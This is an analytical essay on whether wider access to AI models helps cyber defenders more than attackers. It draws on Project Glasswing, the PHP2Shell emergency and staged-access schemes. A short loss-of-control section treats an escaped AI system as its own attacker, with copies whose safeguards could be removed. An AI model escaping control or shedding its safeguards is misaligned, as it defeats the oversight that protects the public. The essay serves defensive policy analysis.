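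Repairs also have to spread quickly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before anyone detects them. In this model, a small change in the relative speed of attack and detection has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow some attacks, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that such theories are relevant to companies only if those companies invest in defence.

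The number of attackers matters less when one repair stops all of them. If a browser maker fixes a flaw and every user installs the update, criminals can no longer exploit that flaw, however many of them know about it. But if each attack needs its own response, as with missiles, the defender needs more resources as the number of attackers grows.

Finally, the case for wider access depends on whether a single successful attack would be catastrophic. A bank with good backups can survive an occasional break-in, so it can tolerate a period in which attackers can exploit more flaws, if security improves later. Such a period would be unacceptable for a weapon that could kill millions in one attack.

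These conditions vary so much between technologies that a general verdict on AI would not be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar point about cyber conflict, and argues for shifting the balance towards defence whichever side has the advantage. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), one way to do that is by deciding who gets a tool and when.

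### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic made such a decision in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

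The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because fixing widely used software also protects people without access to Mythos, such as the staff of a hospital that runs Windows.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a method of using the flaw to break in. At writing exploits, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports the finding on exploits, reporting a significant improvement in simulated attacks that required many steps.

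The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the organisations had also started spending much more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

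Holding back the strongest model probably hurts attackers more than defenders, which is a fairly good argument for doing it. An attacker needs an exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. Defenders would still lose something, because they use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. At a partner bank, Mythos also helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

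Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 apparent flaws as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By the date of the report, Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them.

The software model leaves out this delay because it treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it. An attacker who found the same 530 flaws in May could still have used 455 of them. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since the maintainers were still within the customary 90 days, and it may have missed repairs that nobody announced. But it also described maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to write fixes.

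Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That figure includes flaws of any severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. Still, it suggests that paid programmers using an ordinary model may do more for security than exhausted volunteers using a better one.

### The PHP emergency

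PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows how hard it can be to fix a single flaw. In 2024, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the small security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work repeatedly stalled.

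AI-assisted research then showed how serious the problem was. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server running PHP. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another method of attack two weeks later. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two teams found the same fault on the same day, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that similar tools may lead people to similar flaws. This helps defenders if they can finish the repair first, but they cannot rely on secrecy for long, because an attacker with a comparable model might find the fault too. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI had found this fault before attackers did.

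The repair took ten weeks, changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. By the end, people were working around the clock and through weekends. The team planned to release it on 22 October, but on 20 October the flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit, and the next morning another company, Chainguard, published software that already contained the fix. The PHP project brought the release forward to 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

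Some attackers had started even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts from 17 October, four days before the repair was available. By 22 October, a day after the release, about one million internet services were running a repaired version of PHP and about 41 million were running affected versions, according to a count in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

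Many organisations protected themselves in other ways. Japanese banks took services offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Almost four hours before PHP released its fix, the security company CrowdSec gave its customers a filter that blocked the attack.

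By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that had sent attack requests in five days, but found that no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP server. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the security company GreyNoise, reported that an attacker broke into one of the company's decoys twice on 28 October. A quiet break-in at a real company might have gone unnoticed. Even so, Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted".

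Fast patching cannot be the main reason, since so few servers had the repair in the first days. Greig quotes specialists who credit an older precaution called address space layout randomisation. It puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt the memory doesn't know where to aim. Researchers at the security company VulnCheck had already found a way round it, which suggests that it only delayed attackers. Because the flaw was discovered early, defenders had a repair to install during that delay. If criminals had found the flaw first and built a reliable exploit, every affected server would have been exposed with no repair available.

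The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November the project fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from its first attempt to fix PHP2Shell. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted in October. Taking a bank offline is expensive, but the banks had to decide before anyone knew how hard the flaw would be to exploit.

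### Outages as a cost of defence

Hurried repairs can disrupt services. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found, and that this work can cause failures.

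Only one of these outages, the NSA's, has been linked to patching. The US director of national intelligence blamed it on hurried repairs. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

Administrators normally test an update before installing it, because it may conflict with other software. If they skip the tests, they close the security flaw sooner but risk taking the service down. For an online shop, a few hours offline may be better than a break-in, but at a hospital either could harm patients. Hospitals need a spare system for testing updates and staff who can reverse a bad one, which many cannot afford.

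### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Society can use this time to prepare for what people will do with the capability. The buffer ends at different times for different users. The public got Fable 5, with its filters, only two months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. For use without filters, the buffer lasts until a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model or someone steals them.

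The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading models at less than a year, and in December 2026 they were still some months behind. This lag is in general ability, so the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter.

A simple calculation shows whether defenders could finish in that time. Anthropic's scan was on course to uncover nearly 3,900 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, or about four per project. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Suppose that checking and reporting the flaws takes four weeks, that each project repairs one flaw at a time, and that users need six weeks to install the updates, which is about how long the industry usually waits after a repair before publishing details of the flaw.

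| Serious flaws in the project | Checking and reporting | Repair | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 12 | 4 weeks | 24 weeks | 6 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 25 | 4 weeks | 50 weeks | 6 weeks | 60 weeks |

If open-weight models are six months behind, only the project with four flaws finishes in time. If they are a year behind, the project with 12 flaws does too. The one with 25 flaws is late in both cases, but a second programmer who took half the repairs would cut its total to 35 weeks. So extra staff can help a struggling project as much as several more months of secrecy.

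The calculation is optimistic in some ways. The PHP repair took ten weeks instead of two, and many users will not install an update within six weeks, or ever. Later models may also find flaws that Mythos missed, so the work will start again with each large improvement. But AI models can help write and test repairs, and defenders can start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

### Why biology and loss of control are different

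The same buffer may help defenders less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase it.

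After researchers design a treatment, they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. Publishing a model's weights does not speed up clinical trials or manufacturing. Indoor air filters are more promising, but installing them takes builders and money rather than public access to a model that can design viruses. A few selected laboratories could use the model to develop vaccines and tests while everyone else waited for access.

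Loss of control fits the theory even less well, because the attacker would be the AI system itself. Wider access would let more researchers examine a model for dangerous behaviour, and the repairs made through Project Glasswing would make it harder for an escaped system to break into other computers. But wider access would also put more copies, which nobody could recall, in the hands of people who might remove their safeguards or give them too much freedom.

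| Condition | Software flaws | Engineered pathogens | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders repair the weakness for good? | Often, one flaw at a time | Rarely, since an attacker may alter the pathogen | Nobody has a reliable method |
| How fast does a repair spread? | Hours to years | Months to years | Quickly on the developer's servers, but not to downloaded copies |
| How many potential attackers are there? | Many | Few, but AI could add more | Possibly every running copy |
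| Could one success be catastrophic? | Usually not, though an attack on a power grid could be very serious | Yes | Yes |

Wider access seems most helpful to defenders in software, especially where updates are automatic. It seems least helpful for a model that can assist with both programming and making pathogens, because its developer cannot publish the weights for programmers and withhold them from someone who wants to make a pathogen. Developers should therefore base how widely they share a general-purpose model's weights on its riskiest ability.

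### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to a few defenders first and admits more people as repairs progress and safeguards improve. This combines oversight of users, which protects society, with self-defence by the people who repair the software.

Anthropic widened access in several steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. Since August, Daybreak has had one tier for defensive work, such as reviewing code, and another for authorised research into flaws and exploits, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*.

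The main complaint is that someone has to choose the first recipients. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the original programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". A private company chose them, and they gained a security advantage over competitors that had to wait. Anthropic itself suggests that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be better suited to run this work.

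The choice of who gets early access is easier to defend for shared software than for everything else. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation are obvious candidates because so many people depend on their code. But a water company may run old control software that no partner maintains, so large technology companies' repairs will not help it. An independent body could publish its criteria, such as how many people rely on a system and how badly they would suffer if it failed, and let excluded organisations appeal.

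Small projects can also get help through intermediaries. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, worked with the PHP Foundation to scan PHP with Mythos, and an OpenAI programme arranged the audit in which Calif reported its attack. PHP's main shortage was of people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Since July they had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

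Anthropic's spending did not match that need very well. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Maintainers could use the credits to find flaws and write repairs, but not to pay people to check the results, and in May the delays were mostly in work that people had to do.

Adding recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but at least two of the disclosures in the PHP emergency came from companies on the defenders' side. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each organisation only the findings about its own software, which is all most maintainers need.

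A developer also has to decide when to move to the next stage. It could wait until maintainers have repaired a certain share of the most serious flaws, instead of choosing a date in advance. But if repairs were slow, small defenders would wait longer for the model, and a rival could publish comparable weights in the meantime. For software, it therefore makes sense to widen access early, keep the filters on, and pay people to make repairs before an open-weight equivalent appears.
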